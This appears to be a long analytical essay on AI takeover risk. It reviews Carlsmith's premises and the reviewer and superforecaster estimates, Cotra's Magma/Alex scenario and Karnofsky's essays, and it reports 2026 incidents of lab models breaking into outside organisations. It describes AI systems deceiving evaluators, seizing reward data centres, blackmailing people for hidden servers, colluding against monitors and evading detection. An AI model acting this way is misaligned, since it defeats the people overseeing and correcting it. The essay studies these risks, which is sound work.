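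That makes the incidents weaker evidence about the models' goals, but they are still evidence about outside defences. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion. For them, correction depended on Anthropic investigating itself, which it did because a competitor had been open about its own failure.

The two cases bear differently on Carlsmith's three reasons for doubt. One reason is that recognising a problem may not lead to a solution. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and setup of the public ChatGPT product. But this improvement came from changing the model's circumstances, so it does not show that the underlying tendency had gone. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models that stop when a task is impossible.

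Anthropic's incidents bear on whether warning shots will become rarer. The oldest of the three models involved carried on after recognising that it had reached a real company. A newer one considered that the company might be real but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The newest stopped once it realised that its target was real. This may well be a sign of better alignment, as Anthropic cautiously suggests, though it notes that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Carlsmith worries that a model that had only become better at judging when to stop would look much the same from outside.

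The companies' behaviour counts somewhat against the prediction that developers will carry on. Both stopped some of their work, and OpenAI says the response brought significant costs and delays. But these are large, well-known companies with a lot to lose. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones whose code anyone can use, to have comparable abilities soon. The developers of those models may be less careful.

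Governments took longer to act. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that build the most powerful models to assess and limit the dangers those models create. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026. In September, The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into an earlier case, from May, in which thousands of OpenAI agents had allegedly taken control of a German website. OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report.

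The break-ins at Hugging Face and the other organisations then became the Act's first enforcement test, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, since it exempts research and the incidents happened during testing.

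By December 6, the Commission was reportedly preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson would say only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. For a company that sells $10 billion a year, that is $300 million, or 0.03 percent of the trillion dollars of damage in premise 4.

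A public interest law group sued OpenAI in an American court in late September over the Hugging Face attack (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group asks the court to prevent a repeat, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California sued over the same attack in November, and OpenAI complained that the state appeared to be singling it out (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

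So the feedback loops that Carlsmith described did begin, within weeks and without a catastrophe. But more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings, though the models had needed only days to get into Hugging Face. Law this slow may influence what companies do before their next test, but it could not have stopped these models once they were loose. A faster and more ambitious AI would leave even less time for a legal response.

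The lawyers' doubts also reveal a problem for Carlsmith's own argument. Premise 4 counts only deployed systems, but these models did their damage before they were deployed. He mostly accounts for such cases with the percentage point or two he adds to his estimate at the end. That may be too little if companies keep their most capable models in-house, where no customers can complain and regulators may have less authority.

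### How Carlsmith treats each check

Carlsmith's later work extends this treatment. In essays from 2024, he focused more on whether people should want so much control over other minds, and on the liberal norms that let agents with different values live together. In 2025 he began a series on how to solve the alignment problem. In it he again separates an AI's motives from the options open to it, and he gives more attention to restraint by developers and to using AI for safety work. These essays are mostly about what would help, and they contain no new estimates for the six premises.

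| Check | Treatment in the 2021 report | Premises most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Law on the makers | Argues that it can work, and gives reasons why it may fail | 3 and 4 |
| Law on the AI | Argues briefly that enforcement must keep pace with the AI's abilities | 3 and 5 |
| Markets | Argues that lost sales deter unsafe products, but that externalities and competition weaken the effect | 3 and 4 |
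| Rival AIs | Argues that they may help people, or may all be misaligned | 5 |

Carlsmith argues about each of these checks rather than setting any aside by assumption, but he folds the results into broader premises instead of giving each check its own probability. If courts made AI companies fully liable for the harm their systems caused, readers could tell that the probabilities of premises 3 and 4 should fall, but they couldn't work out from the report by how much.

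## How reviewers and superforecasters rated Carlsmith's premises

Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, asked other people to assign their own probabilities to the premises of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Law, markets and rival AIs mostly affect premises 4 and 5, so the answers help separate disagreement about these checks from disagreement about how soon AI will arrive or how hard it will be to align.

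### The commissioned reviews

Twelve reviewers agreed to publication, ten of them under their own names. The named reviewers include the philosophers Tarsney, Thorstad and David Wallace, Kokotajlo, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. The two anonymous reviewers are a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

In the form they filled in, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked whether each part of the argument was persuasive. It also asked for a rough probability for each premise and for the whole argument.

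Two of the reviews disagree sharply about whether people could stop a misaligned AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) argues in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that they probably could, while Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, expects them to fail. The table below gives some of the most informative answers in percent. Soares's figures do not fit it because he used Carlsmith's three-premise version.

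| Reviewer | 1. Possible by 2070 | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to align | 4. $1 trillion of damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Own total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none given | 2 |
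| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The totals are a poor guide to what anyone thinks of the checks. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both give a total of 2 percent. Wallace doubts that anyone will build such systems by 2070, but thinks that if they are built and prove hard to align, enormous damage is almost certain and disempowerment likely. The engineer expects the systems to arrive but thinks that early accidents, and people's responses to them, will probably prevent a trillion dollars of damage. If that much damage does occur, the engineer is as pessimistic as Kokotajlo about what follows, which makes sense, because damage on that scale would show that the responses had failed.

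Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about premise 3. He pointed out that it would be very easy to make exploding trousers by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers would produce exploding ones by accident. Garfinkel considered it an open question whether an AI that kills everyone is more like exploding trousers or a plane that crashes. Carlsmith liked the example, but replied that seeking power might be a very natural failure for a system that plans.

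Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also tried the exercise, without looking at Carlsmith's numbers first. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3 percent but would now say about 4. He thought the small remaining difference from Carlsmith's estimate was mainly because he was more optimistic about possible remedies.

### China, Amazon and the case for correction

In his review, dated August 10, 2021, Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's figures for premises 2, 3 and 4. He halved the figure for premise 5 because he thought people would find it much easier to correct a misaligned AI than Carlsmith supposed.

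Aschenbrenner's argument starts from the agents that already exist. He sees society as a collection of "depraved agents" that keep one another in check by competing. He describes China as a badly misaligned agent that has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, controls the world's second-largest military and probably seeks power. His other example is Amazon, a powerful company whose aims are not very close to humanity's, but which society still restrains and more or less directs towards useful ends. He worries about China, but thinks these cases show that competition and correction are generally very good at containing misaligned agents.

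Aschenbrenner expects dangerous AI systems to arrive in a world already full of capable AIs, including specialised ones for defending computer networks. He says the objection that an AI would be much cleverer than its opponents tends to assume one AI far ahead of everything else. He doesn't think it will be very hard to tell one AI to fight another, and finds it implausible that many different kinds of system would all go wrong in the same way.

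He also thinks computing power gives people a physical way to control AI. If an AI began to take over, the US Navy could intercept chip shipments, and missiles could destroy its data centres. A frightening failure might lead governments to ban such systems while researchers used weaker AIs to work on alignment.

Deception is the counterargument he takes most seriously. An AI might behave well for a decade while people gradually gave it control of everything, including the military. But the AI would have to pass every test for years, and rival countries would have to adopt the same or very similar systems, because otherwise an opposing army could still stop it.

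Finally, he argues that society is already too cautious about new technology. During the coronavirus pandemic, regulators suspended the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over extremely rare side effects. In 2020 no country deliberately infected volunteers to test vaccines faster, although he thinks a country that did so could have had a vaccine six months earlier and gained a huge competitive advantage.

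Carlsmith replied in comments on the review, mainly by repeating the report's point that AIs could hold one another in check while people lost all influence. He added the example of evenly matched AIs that each want to maximise clicks on a different website, in a world where humans can't compete with any of them.

For Aschenbrenner's argument to work, people and the tools they control have to stay competitive. Carlsmith sees two ways this could happen. People could build aligned AIs that are as capable as the misaligned ones, which he thinks would be great but may be too difficult. Or they could rely on other advantages, such as control of chips, good cybersecurity and existing armies. He calls the second option a "temporary fix if it works at all", because the misaligned systems would keep improving.

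He also thinks misalignment could be widespread without any conspiracy, because if nobody has worked out how to align these systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. Ordering one misaligned AI to fight another is also risky, because people would give their own AI more autonomy and resources to help it win. He notes that training a system uses much more computing power than running it, so a trained AI might be dangerous with only a small share of the world's chips. It might also hide those chips, or persuade people that nothing was wrong.

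Carlsmith conceded that society's caution about technology was encouraging, though he cited risky research on viruses as a counterexample. He would find it very comforting if specialised AIs proved as useful for gaining power as AIs that plan and understand strategy. He also expected misaligned AIs of moderate ability to bargain with people, and did not expect them all to unite against humanity.

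The comparison with China and Amazon is persuasive about agents that face opponents of similar strength. Amazon obeys courts because the state behind them is stronger than Amazon, and other countries with armies restrain China. In both cases people run the opposition. China and Amazon also depend on people who may be disloyal, a weakness that Bostrom thought an AI might lack. Even so, foreign armies may deter China from invading its neighbours, but they give Chinese citizens little influence over how it governs them.

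### A reviewer who thought 5 percent much too low

Soares gave the three premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 77 percent. Carlsmith gave the same premises 65, 35 and 20 percent. They differ most on the last premise, which covers everything from deployment to catastrophe.

Soares, like Bostrom, thinks in terms of decisive strategic advantage. He expects that an AI could gain one just by thinking well enough, through much the same route as in Yudkowsky's story of the emailed DNA order. Carlsmith asked him for routes that did not involve advanced biotechnology, nanotechnology or unlimited hacking, and remarked that takeover stories are harder to tell without these.

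Soares also has little faith in institutions. He predicts that the last stage before dangerous AI will resemble *Catch-22*, with everyone fumbling. In one example, developers notice an AI drawing up plans to kill everybody, and retrain it until the plans stop appearing in their tests. In another, a company deploys an unsafe system because a government has already stolen the code and is using it even more recklessly. In his replies, Carlsmith predicts a much bigger reaction if the head of an AI company saw literal plans for killing people. He adds that some kinds of incompetence could help, such as an excessive public backlash to small accidents.

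Soares cites the world's response to the coronavirus as evidence of incompetence, while Aschenbrenner cites it as evidence of caution. Both are partly right, since regulators quickly suspended a product they controlled, but governments struggled to contain a virus that was already spreading. If AI is similar, the pandemic gives some reason to trust checks on AI developers, but much less to trust checks on an AI that has escaped.

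### The superforecasters' estimates

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have *superforecasters* review Carlsmith's report. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The FTX Future Fund had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed.

Twenty-one superforecasters took part, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts. In September 2022, they each worked alone on a survey very similar to the earlier reviewers' form. They then moved to a platform where they could challenge one another and revise their answers, and other superforecasters added estimates. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the results of the final round, held in May 2023.

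| Premise | Carlsmith | Median, working alone | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Hard to align | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six, estimated directly | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far more optimistic about the rest. On every premise, the May 2023 median was further from his figure than the earlier median. New people had joined by then, so the shift does not show how many of the original group changed their minds. Individual estimates also varied widely among the original 21, from 0.001 to 100 percent for premise 4 and from zero to 70 percent for premise 5.

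Carlsmith's post links to the individual reviews but doesn't summarise their arguments, and one commenter asked what justified such low figures for premises 4 and 5. Carlsmith wrote that the arguments he had read so far had not moved him much. He was also unsure how much to defer to the numbers alone, since superforecasters have less of a track record on long-term questions. He was least inclined to defer on premise 6, which he regards as substantially a question of ethics. Still, he became somewhat more sceptical of his own estimate.

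He suggested that good forecasters may be better at weighing considerations than at explaining them. If so, a low number could be informative even when the argument given for it is weak. But readers can't tell from a figure of 5 percent alone whether a forecaster trusts governments, expects friendly AIs to help, or doubts that any AI will be that powerful.

### How much of the gap comes from premises 4 and 5

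Because the premises' probabilities are multiplied together, the gap between two people's estimates can be measured by how many times the higher product must be halved to reach the lower one. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44 percent and the superforecasters' final medians to about 0.2 percent, a gap of 7.7 halvings. The table uses halvings to break down the gap between Kokotajlo and several others.

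| Compared with Kokotajlo | Premises 1 to 3 | Premises 4 and 5 | Premise 6 | Total halvings | Share from 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, May 2023 | 0.3 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 7.7 | 79% |
| Anonymous engineer | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 76% |
| Carlsmith | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 56% |
| Thorstad | 11.8 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 44% |
| Aschenbrenner | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 43% |
| Garfinkel | 3.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 6.7 | 37% |

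The superforecasters' low total therefore comes almost entirely from what they expect to happen after a dangerous system exists. If they had kept their own figures for premises 1 to 3 and used Carlsmith's for premises 4 to 6, their total would have been about 10 percent, twice his.

The individual sceptics are more divided. Garfinkel is optimistic mainly because he expects alignment to be easier. Aschenbrenner wrote the fullest defence of external checks, but premises 1 to 3 lower his total as much as premises 4 and 5 do. His total would rise from about 0.5 percent to 1.3 percent if he used Carlsmith's figure for premise 1.

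These shares are approximate, partly because premises 4 and 5 do not measure confidence in checks alone, and partly because multiplying medians can mislead. The superforecasters' final medians multiply to 0.2 percent, but their direct estimate was 1 percent. When they worked alone, the product was higher than the direct estimate, at 0.9 percent compared with 0.3 percent. Kokotajlo's direct estimate was 65 percent, while his premises multiply to 44 percent. In a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he blames the *multiple-stage fallacy*, the tendency of a long list of premises to produce too low a total. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, or may hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability.

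### What the reviewers could not agree they were estimating

Garfinkel found premises 4 and 5 hard to judge separately. The trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 could mean a financial crash, a pandemic or a government policy that slows growth, and some of these would be much more alarming than others. Two reviewers who both wrote 50 percent might have had different disasters in mind. Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous. He added that premise 4 doesn't cover the possibility that AIs build a thriving economy of their own and outgrow human institutions without causing any damage.

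Garfinkel was also unsure what would count as disempowerment, and whether it would happen in a single disaster or gradually. Carlsmith replied that he gave most weight to two possibilities. In one, some of the AIs gain something like a decisive strategic advantage. In the other, misaligned systems around the world gain power separately over a fairly short period, perhaps less than five years. He was more optimistic about slower versions, because people would have time to notice and coordinate. His premises don't require a fast change or a small group of winners, but his 40 percent for premise 5 depends partly on both, so his argument has more to do with Bostrom's than it may seem.

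The estimates also came from a small group that was far from a random sample. Many of the named reviewers already worked on AI risk or had written about it. The superforecasters were more independent, though how much effort they made is hard to know. A participant in a separate tournament on existential risks commented on Carlsmith's post that most superforecasters there had not engaged with the arguments in any depth. Good Judgment at least asked the 21 in its exercise to read a report and write a review.

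### How the forecasts have aged

All these estimates predate the rapid AI progress of 2025 and 2026, which superforecasters generally did not foresee. In *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

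This record has little direct effect on the superforecasters' total for Carlsmith's argument. They already gave premise 1 an 80 percent probability, and raising it to 100 percent would increase the product of their medians from 0.21 to 0.26 percent.

The indirect effect could be much larger. In May 2023 the superforecasters gave artificial general intelligence only a 12 percent chance of existing by 2043. Anyone who expected decades of preparation should be less confident that people will correct AI failures if powerful systems arrive much sooner. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if such AI came after 2070. Aschenbrenner wrote that his longer timelines were an important part of his optimism, because people would have more experience and better tools by then. By 2024 he was arguing publicly that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, so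 his 20 percent estimate for premise 5 reflects timelines he no longer holds.

Todd's comparison does not test the superforecasters' beliefs about institutions. A person can underestimate how quickly AI companies will grow and still be right that governments would shut down a dangerous system in time. The escapes of July 2026 are closer to a test of those beliefs, though a weak one.

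## Cotra's scenario: checks set aside by assumption

Much of Carlsmith's report is about whether people would notice a dangerous AI and stop it. Cotra deliberately leaves that question out of *Without specific countermeasures*. She had found that conversations about AI takeover, by which she means an uprising or coup by AI systems, kept turning to how people would respond to warning signs and whether anyone would build such powerful systems at all. In the paper, she assumes pessimistic answers to both and works out what would follow.

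### Three assumptions and a conditional claim

Cotra argues that misaligned AI is more likely than not to take over if three assumptions all hold:

- *Racing forward*: AI companies aggressively train the most powerful models they can, and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity combined if they were so inclined.
- *HFDT scales far*: HFDT is "human feedback on diverse tasks", which means rewarding one large model for doing well at many kinds of work, mostly as people judge it. If companies apply this method to larger models and harder tasks, they eventually get models that can advance science on their own and keep growing more powerful.
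- *Naive safety effort*: companies work hard to make their models behave well from day to day, but take only the most basic and obvious actions against a takeover.

Cotra finds the assumption about HFDT plausible enough to be worth exploring, but doesn't defend it. She adopts the two assumptions about companies' behaviour as a starting point for discussion, "not because I believe they are true". She argues that preventing a takeover would probably take more than the usual precautions, though she doesn't think it has to be extremely difficult.

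"More likely than not" is therefore Cotra's estimate of the risk if her assumptions hold. The overall risk also depends on how likely they are to hold and on the risk if they don't. Suppose the assumptions have a 30 percent chance of holding, and the chance of takeover is 60 percent if they hold and 10 percent if they don't. The overall risk is then 25 percent. Cotra gives no such figures, and someone who thinks companies will almost certainly pause in time could accept her argument and still put the risk very low.

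### Magma and Alex

In Cotra's story, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do a scientist's work at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate what people do at their keyboards. Magma then gives Alex a huge range of tasks and rewards it based on the results. For a programming task, Magma might reward fast code without bugs. For a business task, it might reward advice that sounds sensible or works out well, and penalise illegal plans.

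When Magma's staff catch Alex lying or cheating, they change the training until the behaviour stops, then test for it again. Eventually no test they can devise finds anything wrong. Cotra expects this process to fix most of the faults that would embarrass a company, such as prejudiced speech or an AI deleting all of a customer's code.

But the rewards depend on what people *think* is good behaviour. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have lost reward for saying that the Earth goes round the Sun. Modern evaluators have blind spots too. By this stage Alex knows that it is a model in training and understands its evaluators well, so it earns the most reward by looking as honest and helpful as possible, and by deceiving people where that earns more. Cotra calls this *playing the training game*. She says it does little harm in the laboratory, since employees and politicians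 behave like this all the time.

Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to work on research, with access to the internet. The copies think much faster than people, and they design better chips and software and earn money for more hardware, so there are soon more copies and they are smarter. Decades of innovation take months. Magma's staff are like someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They can no longer judge particular decisions, such as how many widgets a factory in Tulsa should make, so they reward Alex for broad results such as higher profits.

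At that point a takeover becomes Alex's best strategy. If it wants reward, it can seize the data centre that records the rewards, or take hostage the people who enter them. If it has picked up other goals, it can probably achieve them better once nobody can retrain it. Cotra accepts that Alex might have developed a real wish to help people. But to keep its rewards, an Alex with that wish would have had to play the training game as ruthlessly as an Alex with any other goal, so training would not have favoured that wish over many other goals.

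The better Alex does by obeying, the surer of success it must be before it attempts a takeover. Suppose, on an invented scale, obedience brings 90 points, a successful takeover 100 and a failed one nothing. Alex should then wait until its chance of success is above 90 percent. If Magma punishes failed attempts with a loss of 90 points, the threshold rises to about 95 percent. Punishment therefore makes attempts rarer, but those that still happen are better prepared. Cotra similarly argues that if Magma catches an early attempt in training and takes the obvious step of penalising it, the likely result is a more patient Alex.

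One reader asked why Alex would take control of humanity when it could get its rewards by controlling a data centre or Magma itself. Cotra answered that people would try to take the data centre back. In a reply to another comment, she added that AIs which try to escape human control are in effect at war with humanity, because people could destroy the buildings they run on. So Alex has a reason to disarm the rest of the world because others might stop it.

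### Which checks the assumptions remove

The assumption of racing forward rules out most legal constraints on AI developers before the danger arrives. Magma does not stop voluntarily, no regulator orders it to, and no treaty covers the whole industry. The assumption of a naive safety effort rules out special precautions, such as methods for reading a model's internal computation or for helping human supervisors keep up with a system smarter than they are. It also means that Magma responds to a failed takeover attempt by adjusting the rewards and carrying on.

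The definition of racing forward includes models that could defeat all of humanity combined, although neither of these labels refers to courts, banks or armies acting against the AI. Cotra stipulates the same ability for Alex's copies. If they could defeat everyone together, they could defeat any institution that tried to restrain them. Cotra's post therefore assumes the step from seeking power to getting it, and her argument is about why Alex would *want* to take over.

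The simplified setup has no rival AIs. One company, Magma, trains one model from scratch in a single run, then releases it into a world where science and the economy are growing at roughly the usual pace. Cotra thinks a different path is more likely, in which AI improves more slowly, different models specialise in different work, and companies train them for years while people are already using them. She chose the simpler story because it is easier to explain and could happen if powerful AI came very soon. In 2022 she thought there was a more than 5 percent chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about an explosion in science and technology, would arrive within ten years.

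Cotra thinks one of her simplifications understates the risk. She assumes that Alex cannot escape during training, though she finds such escapes plausible. The July 2026 escapes support her on this.

### Other models as supervisors

Cotra believes a more realistic story would reach the same broad conclusion unless it changed one of the three assumptions. In a footnote, she says the most important possible exception is a world that already contains many models almost as intelligent as Alex. People might use those models to supervise Alex, and the models might do it better than humans. She doubts this because turning the idea into a method that would stop Alex playing the training game is far from simple. The supervisors would also have to be very capable themselves, so there might not be much time to use them before AI became too powerful to control.

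In another footnote, Cotra mentions setting copies of Alex against one another and rewarding them for exposing each other's lies. She says many schemes of this kind are possible, but all of them seem to require a lot of caution.

These doubts are reasonable, but the exception matters much more than its place in a footnote suggests. Cotra roughly expects a world with many capable models, so by her own account the story leaves out a possible check that would probably exist. Her partial reply is that earlier models would also have sped up research, leaving people less time to understand each new system. She is "not convinced" that the situation would be significantly safer overall.

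### How competition becomes a pressure

If Magma caught Alex attempting a takeover, it could shut Alex down. Cotra says in a footnote that this could be extremely costly if competitors are close behind. Unless Magma has a very long lead, keeping Alex off probably means somebody else releases a similar system, perhaps a more dangerous one.

Competition affects even a company that cares only about safety. Suppose Magma thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a competitor will soon release an equally dangerous model. Holding Alex back would then mean giving up all the income from it while removing only a fifth of the danger, rather than all of it as would happen without competitors.

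Competition can still make products safer when customers can see the fault. If Alex insulted people or deleted their files, customers would switch to another supplier, so Magma has a commercial reason to fix such problems. But no customer can tell that Alex would seize power in a few years, because until then it is an excellent product. When buyers can't see a danger, competition doesn't reward companies for removing it, and the large reward for being first can push them to neglect it.

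With a long lead, Magma would be under less pressure and could stop for a while, but nobody else would have an AI strong enough to resist Alex. Cotra treats these two effects separately in footnotes.

At the end of the post, Cotra argues that the assumption of racing forward may prove accurate. The benefits of powerful AI would be obvious, in medicine and energy for example, and a company or country that pulled ahead could gain a drastic economic or military advantage. But the evidence of danger might stay ambiguous. If models stop misbehaving in tests, optimists will conclude that the training works, and pessimists that the models have learned what is being tested. She sees no practical experiment that both sides would accept, because nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to overthrow civilisation. She expects that someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, will try to race, and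 that everyone else will feel at least some pressure to get there first. She thinks worldwide caution is possible but would probably need a lot of preparation.

If companies do race, she adds, the assumption of a naive safety effort may also be accurate, because the least cautious developers will be ahead. The two assumptions therefore tend to hold or fail together. If each had a 50 percent chance of holding, the chance of both holding would be 25 percent if they were independent, but 40 percent if racing made a naive safety effort 80 percent likely.

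This closing argument is short and fairly general. Cotra doesn't consider any comparable industry, and Carlsmith's example of drug companies counts against her argument, although a drug cannot deceive the people testing it, as Alex might.

### Would liability keep Alex in the laboratory?

One reader who otherwise found the post compelling thought the deployment was the least believable part. The reader wrote that executives at large technology companies were already terrified of releasing powerful, open-ended AI because of legal liability and bad publicity.

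Executives have become much bolder since 2022, and the leading companies now sell agents that browse the web, write software and act on their users' behalf. Letting millions of copies run research that nobody understands would still be a much bigger step, but Cotra's account of the training suggests why liability might not prevent it. Magma has already removed the faults that lead to lawsuits and embarrassing headlines, so its lawyers would see a product with an excellent record. In a negligence case, a victim usually has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and Magma has done everything that companies normally do. Strict liability, which would make Magma pay even if it had been careful, would be a stronger deterrent, but only for harms that left the courts able to enforce it.

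Holden Karnofsky, who managed Cotra at Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, answered a similar objection to one of his own stories. A reader had argued that people would not let a barely tested AI loose with a bank account, partly because they would be liable if it stole money, and that the bank would call the police if it did. The reader suggested that people could check an AI's plan before anyone carried it out. Karnofsky thought such precautions sensible but expensive, and feared that people would skip them when competition was intense and the AI always seemed to perform better with less supervision. He also noted that the whole story might play out in a few years, while good regulation often takes much longer.

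The reader's argument was more convincing than Karnofsky's about obvious crimes. If an AI steals money from a bank, the bank will notice and the AI's owner will hear about it. Karnofsky's reply is stronger for harm that nobody notices at the time, which is the kind that matters in Cotra's story.

### Winning by numbers

Cotra's post assumes that the AIs could defeat humanity. Karnofsky had argued for this in an earlier essay, without relying on superintelligence. He noted that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. If training takes as much computing as running one copy for 300 million years, then hardware that can train the model in a year can run 300 million copies for the next year. Using a forecast by Cotra, he estimated that the developer of the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies. That is over a thousand times as many workers as Intel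 or Google employed, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to pay for more copies.

*How AI could take over the world*, an interview with Karnofsky by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the possible total even higher, at tens or hundreds of billions of such minds. If the world's computers could run that many, machines would do most of the thinking on earth even if none was cleverer than a person.

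People could respond by switching off the servers, so in Karnofsky's account the AIs would need a base that was safe from shutdown. They might persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or send a company false records that showed them hard at work. He points out that such a base would officially belong to a human, so the authorities might find it very hard to detect the danger and act on it. This is one of the few passages in these writings that explain how an AI might get around the law instead of assuming that it would be too powerful for the law to matter.

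Large numbers help the AIs only if they act together. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Karnofsky says that AIs with different goals might balance one another, but that relying on this would make him very nervous. Companies that use similar training methods might all end up with AIs that have the same goals. Even AIs with different goals might join forces against people. Yudkowsky expected superintelligences to do this, while Karnofsky calls it only a possibility but extends it to AIs no smarter than people.

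A reader of the earlier essay raised an objection that also applies to this extension. AIs of human ability would have to find one another, establish trust and agree on a plan, and almost anything that helped them do this would also help people watch them. If they plotted by email, an overseer could read the messages, or pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan. Karnofsky replied that the reader was assuming powerful methods for keeping AIs aligned, which nobody could take for granted. The reader answered that, however good those methods were, a world where AIs can easily trust one another is probably also one where people can more easily check up on them.

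The objection works well against plots between AIs from different companies. Copies of one model are a harder case, since they might need very little communication to know what the others want. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay, is fairly optimistic even about copies. It argues that a model currently behaves so differently under different instructions that one copy can monitor another, as separate employees can. If models had an agenda of their own, a hundred monitors could all collude with the agent they were watching. The essay says this would become more likely if models began to show lasting goals that stay the same in every role, or if companies replaced their many separate agents with a single one that deals with everybody. Researchers can test for such goals, and companies can choose to keep their agents separate.

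### AI checks and balances

Cotra promised that Karnofsky would relax her assumptions in later essays, and he did so gradually. *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* still assumes that companies race and take no specific countermeasures, but the companies in it notice warning signs and respond. For instance, when an AI embezzles money, its developer retrains it or withdraws it from use. Karnofsky worries that the systems left in use will increasingly be those good at avoiding detection.

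Suppose half of 1,000 AI systems would steal if they could, and their owners catch and withdraw the 400 clumsiest thieves. Thieves now make up 17 percent of the remaining systems, down from 50 percent, so the withdrawals have done a lot of good. But known thefts have stopped entirely, which wrongly suggests that the problem is gone. Regulators recalling bad products, or customers abandoning them, would have the same two effects.

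In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky describes three hopes for how a takeover might be prevented. The first is that researchers learn to read an AI's aims directly from its internal workings. He gave a basic version of this about even odds if powerful AI were less than a decade away. The second is to build AIs that are safe because they are limited, for example to short-term aims. The third is "AI checks and balances", in which people use some AIs to criticise, supervise and even rewrite others.

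He explains the third hope with Cotra's analogy of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child cannot tell honest candidates from crooks, but if the candidates have to criticise one another, the child may need only to check some simple facts. *Response to Holden’s alignment plan* describes the idea as an ecosystem of differently trained AIs that interact under rules designed to "weed out" bad properties. Training the AIs differently makes it less likely that they all have the same flaw.

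In Karnofsky's version, people arrange the contest between AIs and set its rules, whereas the rivalry Aschenbrenner had in mind was unplanned. Karnofsky's version can therefore work inside a single company, even one far ahead of its competitors, but only if that company chooses to set it up.

Karnofsky thinks all three hopes look much better if companies are cautious. He expects limited AIs to be less useful in the end than unlimited ones, so companies that race will be tempted to drop the limits. In *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it’s developed*, part of a related series, he supposes that Magma could build transformative AI within a year and has between six months and two years to take special measures before anyone else is likely to deploy it. This relaxes the racing assumption only by giving Magma a lead.

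A lead is also part of Karnofsky's wider plan, which 80,000 Hours summarizes as alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI company, and good information security. Another reader pointed out that every company may believe it is the careful one and treat this as a reason to keep building. Karnofsky agreed this was a concern and hoped safety standards would make it clearer when a company should pause. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* opposes measures that reduce competition between AI providers, because they could leave a small group of unelected people in control.

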